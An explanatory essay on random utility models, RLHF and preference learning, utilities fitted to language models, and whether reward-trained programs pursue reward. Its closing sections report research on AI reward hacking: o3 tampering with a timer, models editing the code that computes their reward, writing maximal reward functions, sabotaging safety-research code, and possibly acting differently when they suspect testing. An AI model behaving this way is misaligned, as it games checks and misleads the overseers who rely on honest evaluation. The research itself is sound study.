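Solving for the gap gives ln(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds. The holidaymaker's gaps are then about 1 and 2, so the lake's utility is 0.67.

The two curves are so similar that the choice between them hardly matters here, but other noise can move the lake further. Cauchy noise, for example, produces extreme errors much more often:

| Noise | Mountains minus lake | Lake minus home | Lake, with home at 0 and the mountains at 1 | Predicted share choosing the mountains over home |
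|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.61 | 1.17 | 0.66 | 96% |
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | 0.99 | 1.99 | 0.67 | 95% |
| Cauchy | 0.88 | 2.53 | 0.74 | 91% |

We can test the models against the last column, because we have not yet used her choices between the mountains and home. If she chose the mountains only 80% of the time, none of the three models would fit. Telling 95% from 96% reliably would take more than a thousand repetitions, so in practice people choose between the first two models for convenience.

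R. Duncan Luce derived the Bradley–Terry formula in 1959 from the condition that the ratio between the chances of choosing two options must not depend on what else is available. Each option then has a positive weight, e^u, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. If home has a weight of 1, the lake has 7.3 and the mountains 19.8, so with all three available she picks the mountains 70% of the time, the lake 26% and home 4%. The condition is doubtful when options are near-copies of each other. If a second travel agency offers the same week at the same lake, the formula lowers the mountains' share to 56%, although the extra offer should not make her like the mountains any less.

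### Whose noise it is

Economists took up these models in the 1970s through the work of Daniel McFadden, who recalled in ACCESS Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Jacob Marschak and Luce. He wanted to predict choices such as whether people travel by car or bus, where nobody can buy a little more of one and a little less of the other. McFadden wrote each person's utility for an option as v + e, where v is the same for everyone with the same recorded characteristics, such as age and income, and e covers everything the researcher has not recorded. If e has a Gumbel distribution, the difference between the values of e for two options has a logistic distribution, which leads to Luce's formula. Economists call the result the logit model.

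The formula is the same as the psychologists' but means something different. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000) explains that for Thurstone and Luce a person's choices are themselves random, whereas for McFadden each person chooses deterministically and only the researcher lacks information. If 73% of similar travellers choose the mountains, perhaps 73% always would and 27% never would. Such shares are enough to predict how many people will take a new train line, but they do not show that any traveller is torn between the options.

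In either reading, the noise sets the unit of utility. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but doubling every utility changes them unless the noise doubles too. Suppose the holidaymaker answers more carelessly when she is tired, and chooses the mountains over the lake only 62% of the time and the lake over home 73%. Her logit gaps shrink to about 0.5 and 1. The lake stays at 0.67 on a scale where home is 0 and the mountains are 1, but an observer who ignores the change in noise will conclude that tiredness has halved how much she cares about holidays.

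### Frequent choices and large benefits

The lake now has a third utility, alongside the 0.8 from her choices among lotteries and the 0.5 from her own judgement of the steps between holidays. No random utility model with the same noise for every pair can reproduce 0.5, because she chooses the lake over home more reliably than the mountains over the lake, so the gap between home and the lake must be the larger one. Heavy-tailed noise could reproduce 0.8, but only by coincidence, because her consistency in choosing between holidays does not depend on how she feels about risk.

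How consistently people choose an option is also a poor guide to how much better it is. If one website sells a week at the lake for €600 and another sells the same week for €599, nearly everyone will choose the cheaper one every time. The logit gap is then enormous, although the benefit is one euro. People are consistent when a comparison is easy, and it is easy when one option is better in some respects and worse in none, however small the difference. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives two examples from text. Readers almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so a Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

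### How language models are trained on such scores

Many developers of language models use the Bradley–Terry formula in a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual steps:

1. Developers train a language model to predict text, then train it further on examples of good answers.
2. The model produces two or more answers to each of many prompts, and people called annotators say which they prefer. In one dataset, somebody asked who the South African president was. One model named Jacob Zuma, another named Cyril Ramaphosa and warned that this might have changed, and the annotator preferred the second answer.
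3. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score. It is often a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that produces a single number.
4. They adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the loss for one comparison in step 3 is

−ln σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, other answer)).

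This is the cross-entropy of the Bradley–Terry prediction. A model that scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other has a loss of 0.31, and one that scores it one point lower has a loss of 1.31.

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. If we added 5 to the score of every answer about South Africa, the reward model would fit the data equally well. So an answer that scores 3 on one prompt is not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. This does not matter in step 4, because the language model produces only the answers, not the prompts.

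In step 4, developers usually maximise the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. If the penalty has a weight of τ, the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/τ).

For two answers equally likely to begin with, a one-point advantage and a τ of 0.5 make the better one about 7.4 times as likely as the other. Another popular method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model. It solves this formula for r and substitutes the result into the loss above, so the language model's own probabilities serve as scores.

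A language model's policy is a lottery over answers for each prompt, and training ranks these lotteries by their average score. Training therefore treats the scores as von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities, though nobody asked the annotators about lotteries. This can misrank lotteries, as it does for the holidaymaker. She slightly prefers the travel agency's raffle, which mostly offers the lake, to the airline's, which offers only the mountains or home. Her logit score for the lake is 0.67, so the agency's raffle averages 0.67 and the airline's 0.75. A program that averaged her logit scores would wrongly pick the airline's raffle.

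### Training on strength of preference

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method can always find the best language model from labels that show only which answer is better. Suppose two models differ on two prompts, and each gives the better answer to one of them. Two developers agree about which answers are better but disagree about which prompt matters more, so they want different models. Their labels are identical, so any method chooses the same model for both and is wrong for one of them.

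If a developer's preferences between whole models satisfy the vNM axioms, each answer to each prompt can be given a score so that the sum of a model's scores over prompts ranks the models. The scores are unique up to adding a separate constant for each prompt and multiplying by one positive factor common to all prompts. Simple labels lack this common factor. Whitfill and Slocum derive this result from Anscombe and Aumann's framework, with prompts as the states and answers as the outcomes. Utilities have to vary with the state because the same answer can be excellent for one prompt and useless for another.

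Choice frequencies would add some information if many people compared the same two answers, but preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. A reward model can still estimate frequencies by generalising across similar pairs. These estimates would then measure how consistent the choices are, and would have the same drawbacks as in the spelling example.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other, and collected over 25,000 amounts. This took roughly 6–10% longer than a simple choice. One annotator would have paid 6.34, in standardised units, to replace an error message with an explanation of data structures, but only 0.13 to replace one accurate description of the nuclear family with a more formal one. The amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than they would under the logistic distribution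 that the Bradley–Terry model implies.

They then compared direct preference optimisation with a version that fits differences in score to the stated amounts. The first two rows below come from a simplified test, in which the two candidate models differed on only three prompts and annotators could say which model they preferred overall. The other rows come from training a language model with 7 billion parameters:

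| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected the model that the annotator preferred (401 cases) | 83.3% | 90.3% |
| The same, in the 48 cases where the methods disagreed | 33.3% | 91.7% |
| Gave the preferred answer on new examples | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated amounts | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, where the answers differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
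| The same, where they differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard test | 3.8% | 5.9% |

With the amounts, the model was right no more often overall, but it was right more often on the comparisons that mattered more. In a further experiment with simulated annotators, whose true scores were known, training on differences in score gave a 50% higher average score than training on choices.

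The evidence for real annotators is weaker than for simulated ones. The real annotators did not have to pay the amounts they named. Dyer and Sarin's objection to measuring strength of preference by willingness to pay also applies, though it matters little for small sums. Whitfill and Slocum divided each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which also assumes that all five annotators cared equally strongly overall.

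*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) estimates the strength of preferences from response times, which developers may already have. People tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger, but some people are faster than others, so the method compares response times only within groups such as one annotator's answers. It then trains the reward model to give larger reward gaps to the faster choices. In simulations, the method needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model. Like frequency, however, speed can overstate the strength of a preference, since a spelling mistake is quick to spot even when it matters little.

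### Why the approximation often works

The order of preferences is enough when a language model can give the best answer to every prompt, because improving one answer then makes no other answer worse. The strength of preferences matters only when there are trade-offs, which do occur in practice. When Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimisation, the loss fell overall but rose for 27% of the examples. Yet their simplified test also supports the usual method. That method selected the preferred model in five cases out of six, and the stated amounts changed the selection in only 48 cases out of 401.

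The penalty for moving away from the original model also limits how far training can exploit errors in the scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that these methods have succeeded on tasks where annotators largely agree. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, traces a line from McFadden's logit model to direct preference optimisation and draws a similar distinction. Such training can produce useful policies even though the comparisons only partly determine the reward, but it does not measure welfare unless there is some further reason to interpret the reward that way. A chatbot's success is therefore good evidence that its reward model ranks typical answers sensibly, but weak evidence about how much better one answer is than another.

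### Pooling people who disagree

The standard reward model treats all annotators as one person with noisy answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show what this does when they really want different things. Suppose 70% of a group prefer the lake to the mountains by one logit unit, and the other 30% prefer the mountains by ten. The average utility of the lake is lower than that of the mountains by 2.3 units. But the share of answers that favour the lake is

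0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−10) ≈ 0.51,

so a reward model that fits this share scores the lake higher. The result would be the same if the minority cared a hundred times as much, because a person can't choose the mountains more than 100% of the time.

Under simplifying assumptions, Aouad and colleagues find that the fitted reward is a weighted average of people's utilities, with less weight on those whose answers are more predictable. In their formula, the weight shrinks in inverse proportion to the strength of preference, so a person's influence levels off instead of disappearing. Their conclusion that the method ignores people with extremely strong preferences is stronger than the formula implies. In the example, the minority still pulls the lake's share down from 73% to 51%.

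Their remedy is to replace cross-entropy with a loss that counts only whether the reward model agrees with each choice, not by how much. If people's utilities are distributed symmetrically around the average, most answers favour the option with the higher average utility, so this loss ranks the options correctly. Aouad and colleagues tested it on language models imitating real people. Compared with the standard method, it reduced disagreement with the group's average preferences from 12% to 8%, and the angle between the estimated and true average utilities from 63° to 41°. The new loss would not help in the example of the lake and the mountains, where opinion is lopsided and most answers favour the option with the lower average utility.

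No analysis of the 51% could resolve that case, because the same share would result if everybody were almost indifferent and preferred the lake by 0.05 units. Halpern and colleagues make the general point that two groups can produce the same frequencies and have different average utilities, unless choice probabilities rise linearly with differences in utility. Asking each annotator for two comparisons instead of one can resolve the ambiguity, under some assumptions about the kinds of people in the group.

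Averaging utilities across people also requires a common unit. Aouad and colleagues justify the average by Harsanyi's theorem, which does not provide one. In their model, the unit comes from the assumption that everybody's noise is equally large. A person who answers carefully is therefore treated as having stronger preferences than one who answers carelessly, and she gets more weight in the average even if she has no more at stake.

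When there are more than two options, the fitted scores can also depend on which options people happened to compare. With enough data and no restriction on the scores, a Bradley–Terry model ranks each answer by how often people prefer it to a randomly chosen alternative. Voting theorists call this the Borda rule. Suppose 60% of a group rank the mountains above the lake and the lake above home, while 40% rank the lake first, home second and the mountains last. For simplicity, everybody answers without noise:

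| Options compared | Mountains' average success | Lake's average success |
|---|---|---|
| Mountains and lake | 60% | 40% |
| Mountains, lake and home | 60% | 70% |
| Four near-identical mountain packages, lake and home | 54% | 52% |

Adding home puts the lake ahead, and adding copies of the mountain package reverses the order again, although nobody's preferences have changed. Language models often produce several versions of the same answer, so the second change is a practical concern. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are close to others, but somebody has to decide which answers count as close.

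Pooled preferences may not form a consistent ranking. If a third of annotators rank three answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. To fit these shares, A would need a score ln 2 higher than B, B a score ln 2 higher than C, and C a score ln 2 higher than A, which is impossible. A reward model fits them best by giving all three answers the same score. One alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, uses no scores and looks for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, that policy would give each answer a third of the time.

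*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* studies how such cycles interact with a reward model's ability to distinguish answers. If the model represents A and C identically, it must give them equal scores and so misses people's preference for C. If it represents them differently, no scores can fit every comparison in the cycle. The paper splits the avoidable part of the cross-entropy into a part due to treating different answers as the same and a part due to fitting inconsistent comparisons with a single score for each answer. In experiments with ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, the first part fell and the second rose as the representation became finer, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

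However, a finer representation cannot by itself raise the lowest achievable total error, because the model can still assign the old scores without using the extra detail. Any increase must come from imperfect training or from limits on which scores are allowed. It is safer to conclude that improving the representation leaves an error that no single score can remove.

### Utilities fitted to language models

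Researchers can apply the same statistical methods to a language model's answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed 23 language models pairs of these outcomes and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated the questions, with the outcomes in both orders, and fitted a Thurstonian model in which every outcome has its own average utility and amount of noise.

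Larger models gave more decisive answers, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random answers. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the trend may have continued since.

The question format accounts for part of the apparent completeness, because a model had to choose even when it had no preference, for example between parrots and property rights. The experimenters also pooled answers from both orders of the options, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent between all outcomes. The growing decisiveness may therefore partly reflect a weaker tendency to favour one position, as well as firmer preferences. The rarity of cycles is harder to explain this way, since neither forced answers nor position effects would make answers about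 different pairs consistent with each other.

A good fit shows that one number per outcome, plus noise, summarises thousands of answers and predicts new ones, but not that the number measures preference. If we asked a language model which of two cities was larger, a Thurstonian model would probably also fit the answers very well, and its "utilities" would be estimates of population. Similarly, the language model's answers about states of the world could follow a consistent idea of what a helpful assistant is supposed to say.

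Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities behave like vNM utilities. They added lotteries to the list, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, estimated each lottery's utility from the model's choices, and compared it with the average utility of the prizes. The difference shrank as models got larger, including for events with unstated probabilities. For example, they compared the utility of a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028 with the average over individual candidates.

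This test is stricter than the vNM axioms. The holidaymaker satisfies all the axioms but would fail the test. She is indifferent between the lake and an 80% chance of the mountains, so a model fitted to her choices would give that gamble the lake's utility of 0.67, while the average utility of its prizes is 0.8. Passing requires the distances between utilities estimated from noise to match those estimated from gambles. For large language models they apparently come close, which is more surprising than the absence of cycles. One mundane explanation for the money lottery results is that larger models are better at arithmetic and compare average payouts, but that does not explain the election results.

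Other tests checked whether the utilities guide behaviour. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. In small scenarios where one state of affairs could lead to another, larger models' utilities for the earlier state were also closer to those of its likely results. This pattern disappeared when the experimenters made the probabilities unrealistic. All of this evidence comes from answers to questions rather than actions with consequences.

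Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, question whether the findings should surprise anyone, given that developers train these models by methods built on rational choice theory. They reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. By their count, 79% never defined values, 82% used preferences in their place and 87% relied on utility maximisation. (The reviewers agreed with each other on the first of these questions only about three quarters of the time.)

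Their objection offers a possible cause of the coherence but does not make it less real. It is also an incomplete explanation, because annotators compare answers to users' requests, and this training does not directly rank pet parrots against property rights. Smart and colleagues did not repeat the experiments. Their stronger point is that calling the fitted numbers "values" assumes that values can all be placed on a single scale, when many philosophers and anthropologists think that people have several values that cannot be reduced to one.

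The most widely discussed numbers in *Utility Engineering* are exchange rates. Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Such a rate depends less on the noise model than the distances between utilities do, because it is based on two outcomes being equally good, and any increasing transformation of the utilities preserves that equality. The same is true of a consumer's marginal rate of substitution. The exchange rate does depend on the shape of the curve for quantities that nobody asked about. If *a* differs between countries, the rate also changes with the number of lives, so a rate of ten to one for one life may not hold for a thousand.

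## Whether a utility function describes an agent or operates inside it

A language model's answers can fit a utility function even if the model doesn't compute one to produce them, and the same is true of people's choices. "She has a utility function" can mean that a function describes her choices, that her mind contains one, or that some process used one to shape her. The third claim is most familiar for machines, because programmers often train them by scoring what they do.

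Each claim can be true when the other two are false. In *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference* (2008), Rubinstein and Salant imagine a person who receives candidates' files in alphabetical order and chooses the first candidate without reading the files. A utility function that ranks candidates alphabetically by name describes these choices perfectly, but the person has no opinion of the candidates.

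For the second claim, suppose the holidaymaker knows exactly how much she wants each holiday, but books by a rule of thumb. She takes whichever of two holidays wins on at least two of three counts:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Mountains | Lake | Home |
| Warmth | Lake | Home | Mountains |
| Short journey | Home | Mountains | Lake |

A traveller chooses the mountains over the lake, the lake over home, and home over the mountains. No utility function represents this cycle of choices, although she has one in mind.

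An aeroplane wing illustrates the third claim. A computer may have tried thousands of shapes to find the one with the least drag, but the finished wing makes no choices and contains no measure of drag.

Even when the first two claims are both true, they may be true of different functions. Rubinstein and Salant describe someone who has a clear idea of what he desires but, because of some fault or a bad rule of thumb, always acts as if he were minimising it. A utility function describes his choices, but it ranks the options in the opposite order from the one in his mind.

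### As-if, choice-based and mentalist readings

Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage claimed only that a utility function describes an agent. In their 1948 paper on gambling and insurance, they compared a person choosing under risk to an expert billiard player, who plays as if he had calculated the angles and forces, whether or not he knows any mechanics. They thought the test of expected utility theory was whether it predicted choices correctly.

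Lehtinen (2013) points out in *Three kinds of 'as-if' claims* that the phrase "as if" can cover different claims. Sometimes it marks an assumption that is false, but not by enough to matter. Sometimes the claim about behaviour is accurate and only the wording is unrealistic, as when a botanist says that a plant grows as if it wanted light. On either reading, the Allais choices count against expected utility theory because they show that some of its predictions are wrong, but evidence that nobody multiplies utilities by probabilities in their head does not count against it.

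Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer took a stricter view in *The case for mindless economics* (2008). They were responding to economists who wanted to test economic models against brain scans and psychological data, and to judge policies by what makes people happy instead of what they choose. Moscati (2021), in *On the recent philosophy of decision theory*, quotes their statement that "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. On this reading, preferring the mountains to the lake means only that one would choose the mountains given the opportunity. Two theories that predict the same choices are then the same theory, and a brain scan cannot refute it.

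One objection is that choices also depend on beliefs. A person may prefer the mountains but book the lake because she wrongly thinks the mountains are fully booked. Another objection is that economists need preferences between outcomes that nobody can choose alone. Suppose two friends book separately, and each would most like to be in the mountains together, next at the lake together, and least of all apart. Each friend's booking can show that she would rather join the other than go elsewhere. But neither can choose where both of them go, so no booking reveals that she prefers being in the mountains together to being at the lake together. Rubinstein and Salant use a game of this form to argue that even the Pareto principle relies on preferences in the mental sense, since it ranks the mountains together above the lake together on the grounds that both friends prefer it.

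The philosopher Daniel Hausman holds that preferences are "total comparative evaluations". On this account, someone who prefers the mountains judges them better after considering everything that seems relevant, including moral commitments and desires. Such a judgement, together with the person's beliefs, can explain a choice. Moscati, who has also criticised the account, cites Erik Angner's objection that economists in practice seldom treat preferences as such demanding judgements and often seem to mean simple desires.

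Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend mental states by comparing economics with other sciences. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, economists could restrict their evidence to choices and still have theories about minds. Dietrich and List's main argument is as follows:

1. The best theories of economic decisions include preferences and beliefs.
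2. In any normal science, we should provisionally accept that what the best theories include is real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.
4. So we should provisionally accept that preferences and beliefs are real.

They count something as a preference, at least provisionally, if it plays the role of motivating what a person does. This makes the conclusion easier to reach but less informative. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* objects that hypotheses about such roles reduce to hypotheses about which inputs lead to which outputs, which is close to the choice-based reading. Moscati objects to the first premise. Some respectable theories, beginning with Herbert Simon's in the 1950s, explain decisions by simple rules without preferences, so "believe the best theory" doesn't settle what is in the mind until we know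 which theory is best.

Dietrich and List argue more convincingly that the question matters in practice. They use an example from Amartya Sen, in which a dinner guest chooses the medium apple when the host offers a large, a medium and a small one, but chooses the small apple when the large one is gone. No ranking of apples fits both choices. The guest may dislike taking the biggest apple, follow a rule of politeness, or want the host's approval. These explanations can predict the same choices at the table but different answers if the guest is questioned, or different behaviour when nobody is watching.

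In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, Thoma (2021) defends the choice-based reading. People choose by habit, impulse, duty or calculation, and economists have also applied the theory to rats and pigeons. A theory with no assumptions about mental causes can cover all of these cases, as long as the choices are consistent. Thoma adds that everyday explanations mention broad desires, such as wanting coffee, whereas the options in decision theory are very specific, such as drinking coffee on a morning when one isn't late and there is enough left for a flatmate. It is implausible that people hold a separate attitude to every such option. We may be able to infer broad desires from a pattern of specific preferences, but Thoma thinks this works better if those preferences only describe choices.

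### Explaining a choice by its utility

Suppose someone asks why the holidaymaker chose the mountains, and an economist answers that they had more utility for her. If utility only summarises preferences, this means she chose the mountains because she preferred them. If preference in turn only summarises choice, it means she chose them because she is someone who would choose them. The same answer would be true whatever she had chosen, so it explains nothing.

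The summary can still be useful. Her indifference between the lake and an 80% chance of the mountains predicted which of two raffles she would pick, and that prediction could have been wrong. Francesco Guala, whose view Moscati describes, treats preferences as dispositions to choose in certain ways given certain beliefs. Similarly, calling sugar soluble tells us that it will dissolve in the next cup of tea, even if we know no chemistry. But we need chemistry to explain why it dissolves, just as we need something other than the numbers that record her preference to explain why she prefers the mountains. That could be her reasons, or a quantity we can measure separately from the choice, such as the pleasure she expects.

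The two readings also differ in what they imply about how people should choose. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the mentalist reading is better for describing people, but that expected utility theory needs the choice-based reading when it serves as a norm. We can see a possible reason in the lake's two numbers. If utility is a summary of her preferences, the norm is to have preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and one can defend it by defending the axioms. If utility is a quantity in her mind, such as the strength of preference that puts the lake at 0.5, the theorem gives her no reason to rank gambles by the average of that quantity, so a mentalist would need a separate argument for averaging.

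The choice-based norm is correspondingly weak. A review of *Decision Theory and Rationality* notes that a theory in which utility merely measures preference can guide an agent only to a certain extent. Such a theory can require consistent preferences, but it does not rule out consistently choosing what one least desires.

### Value signals in the brain

If a brain contains something like a utility function, its activity should vary with how much an animal values an option, regardless of what the option is. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006) tested this in *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*. They recorded from 931 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes, while two monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices.

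The monkeys' choices gave an exchange rate between the juices. Some neurons responded to the value of the chosen juice, measured at this rate. If a monkey was indifferent between one drop of the first juice and four drops of the second, these neurons fired about equally for either. Other neurons responded to the value of one of the juices on offer, and others to which juice the monkey chose. The responses did not depend on which side of the screen an offer appeared on, so they were not simply commands to look left or right.

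Such correlations leave open whether the signal affects the choice. Ballesta, Shi and colleagues tested this in *Values Encoded in Orbitofrontal Cortex Are Causally Related to Economic Choices* (2020) by stimulating the region electrically. A weak current raised the apparent value of individual offers and shifted the monkeys' choices in a predictable direction, while a strong current made their choices more erratic. This is good evidence for the second claim, at least for monkeys choosing between juices.

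These experiments don't show that a brain contains one utility function for everything. The monkeys made the same kind of choice repeatedly, unlike a person deciding once a year where to go on holiday. In 2009 Padoa-Schioppa found that the neurons adapt to the range of values on offer, so that an extra drop produces a smaller response when the offers vary more widely. We therefore can't compare the value of a drop between two sessions by comparing firing rates alone. The experiments also don't show whether the signal measures the animal's wellbeing.

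Gul and Pesendorfer could accept all of this, since their models make no claims about neurons. Dietrich and List also resist replacing preferences with brain processes. They regard minds as a higher level of description, so finding a neural signal would support talk of preferences without making it redundant.

### Programs trained on reward

We know the third claim is true of a trained program because the programmers chose the reward. Whether the program pursues that reward is a separate question, which the reward hypothesis does not answer because it concerns which goals a reward can express.

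Since at least 2019, some AI safety researchers have distinguished between being optimised for something and optimising for it. Natural selection optimised people for leaving descendants, yet people use contraception. They want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sex and families.

The same could happen to a program. Suppose programmers train one to find the exit in many mazes, and the exit is always a red door. They then stop training it and test it in mazes with blue doors and scattered red objects. It may still find the exit, blunder into walls or, most interestingly, go efficiently to the red objects. In the last case, it would be competent at something that was never itself rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) reported this kind of failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a program on a video game in which a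 coin always lay at the far right of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end.

A stronger argument, which researchers have debated since 2022, starts from how the training works. In a simple policy-gradient method, the program takes an action a in state s with probability π(a | s), which depends on parameters θ. After a history with return G, the training algorithm changes the parameters by

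(step size) × G × (slope of ln π(a | s) with respect to θ)

for each action taken. A high return makes those actions more likely in similar situations. The return appears in this formula, but it is not an input to π, so the program can choose actions without representing reward at all.

Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts litter in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever processes led to the action, which probably concerned litter and bins. Learning later that the button delivers reward would not by itself give the robot a motive to press it. The robot may even have a motive not to, because pressing would train it to press the button again instead of picking up litter. On this argument, reward is a tool for shaping a program rather than a description of what the program values. Programmers already treat it this way when they add hints to a reward to speed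 up learning.

One reply is that training selects for high reward, so it should favour programs that aim at reward directly. But if reaching the exit and getting the reward always coincide in training, selection favours both aims equally. The reply is therefore stronger when training includes many situations where the program can get one without the other.

Another reply is that the argument depends on the algorithm. Some programs learn to estimate the future reward from each action and then take the action with the highest estimate, so they do contain something like a utility function. The theoretical agent AIXI also maximises reward by definition. A program that keeps learning after its release has a further use for such estimates, because it must decide when to try something new and when to rely on what has worked before.

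The third reply is that language models differ from the litter robot, which begins training with no concept of reward. A language model has already read about reward, and about AI systems that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. If it considers what would score well and then does it, training can strengthen that way of thinking. Defenders of the original argument have conceded this, and some now consider reward-seeking more likely than they did in 2022.

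### What reward hacking shows

Language models often find ways to score well without doing what the programmers wanted, which is called reward hacking. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that OpenAI's model o3 did this in about 30% of attempts at one set of research tasks, but in under 1% of attempts at a larger set of mostly software tasks. In one case, o3 had to make a program faster and instead tampered with the timer. METR asked o3 ten times whether such behaviour followed the user's intentions, and it answered no every time.

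Defenders of the 2022 argument reply that "reward hacking" covers two kinds of behaviour. A model may exploit a loophole in the task, for example by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Or it may seek the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the program that calculates it. They say nearly all known cases are of the first kind. They add that a model's writing "to get a higher reward, I should do this" is not decisive evidence of the second, because the model might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating a phrase from texts about AI, or seeking reward as a means to something else.

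This reply shows that exploiting loopholes is weak evidence that a model desires reward. A model that cared only about its score would exploit them too, so the behaviour is not evidence against that desire.

Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested the second kind of behaviour in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly sophisticated cheating, from echoing a user's political views to altering a checklist. When they then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, it altered the code in fewer than 50 of about 33,000 trials. Defenders of the 2022 argument cite this low rate, which suggests that reward was not the model's main aim. But a model not trained on the earlier tasks never altered the code, so that training made some difference.

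Two experiments from 2025 give more direct evidence about what such training teaches. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate about a thousand harmless examples of gaming a scoring rule, such as filling a poem with the words a grader would count. The models then behaved in new situations as if they wanted high scores. They preferred less knowledgeable graders, and when asked to write their own reward function, they wrote one that gave them the maximum. So models can learn to pursue scores in general, but these models learned it from examples of just that behaviour, so the experiment does not show that ordinary reinforcement learning has the same effect.

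In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat at programming tasks, then used reinforcement learning to train it on tasks where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated ways, such as sabotaging code for safety research. In another version, the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The scoring was the same in both versions, so the reward function alone cannot determine what a model learns to value. That supports the 2022 argument's main point, although neither version shows what the model was aiming at when it cheated.

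### Evidence that would separate the claims

Choices alone can support only the first claim. Whatever a utility function would choose from a finite number of menus, a simple table listing one answer for each menu would choose as well. So the consistent answers that Mazeika and colleagues found in language models are evidence that a utility function describes them, but not that one operates inside them. To go further, we need other kinds of evidence:

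| Claim | For a person | For a machine |
|---|---|---|
| A utility function describes its choices | Consistent choices, including choices she has not faced before | The same, in situations unlike its training |
| It contains one | A signal in the brain that follows value across different goods, and changes her choices when someone alters it | A quantity inside the program that does the same |
| A process used one to make it | Evidence about what evolution or upbringing favoured | The training code and its records |

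The second row is easier to test in a machine, because researchers can read and change every number in it, though they still have to find the right quantity among billions. If raising a number inside a travel program makes it choose the lake more often, the number might represent the lake's value, or it might just make the program more likely to output the word "lake". If it represents value, changing it should also shift the program's choices among raffles that include the lake, by amounts that fit its other utilities, and should not affect answers to questions such as which holiday is wetter.

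To find out whether a machine pursues reward, we have to separate reward from everything that usually comes with it. We could offer the litter robot a choice between a clean room without a button press and a button press with the litter still on the floor. Similarly, we could offer a person either a pizza she won't enjoy or the enjoyment without the pizza. The machine's choice is informative only if it understands both options and isn't just giving the answer it expects its testers to want. A language model may well have read about such tests, so researchers would also have to check whether what it computes about reward affects its choices when it has no sign that anyone is testing it.
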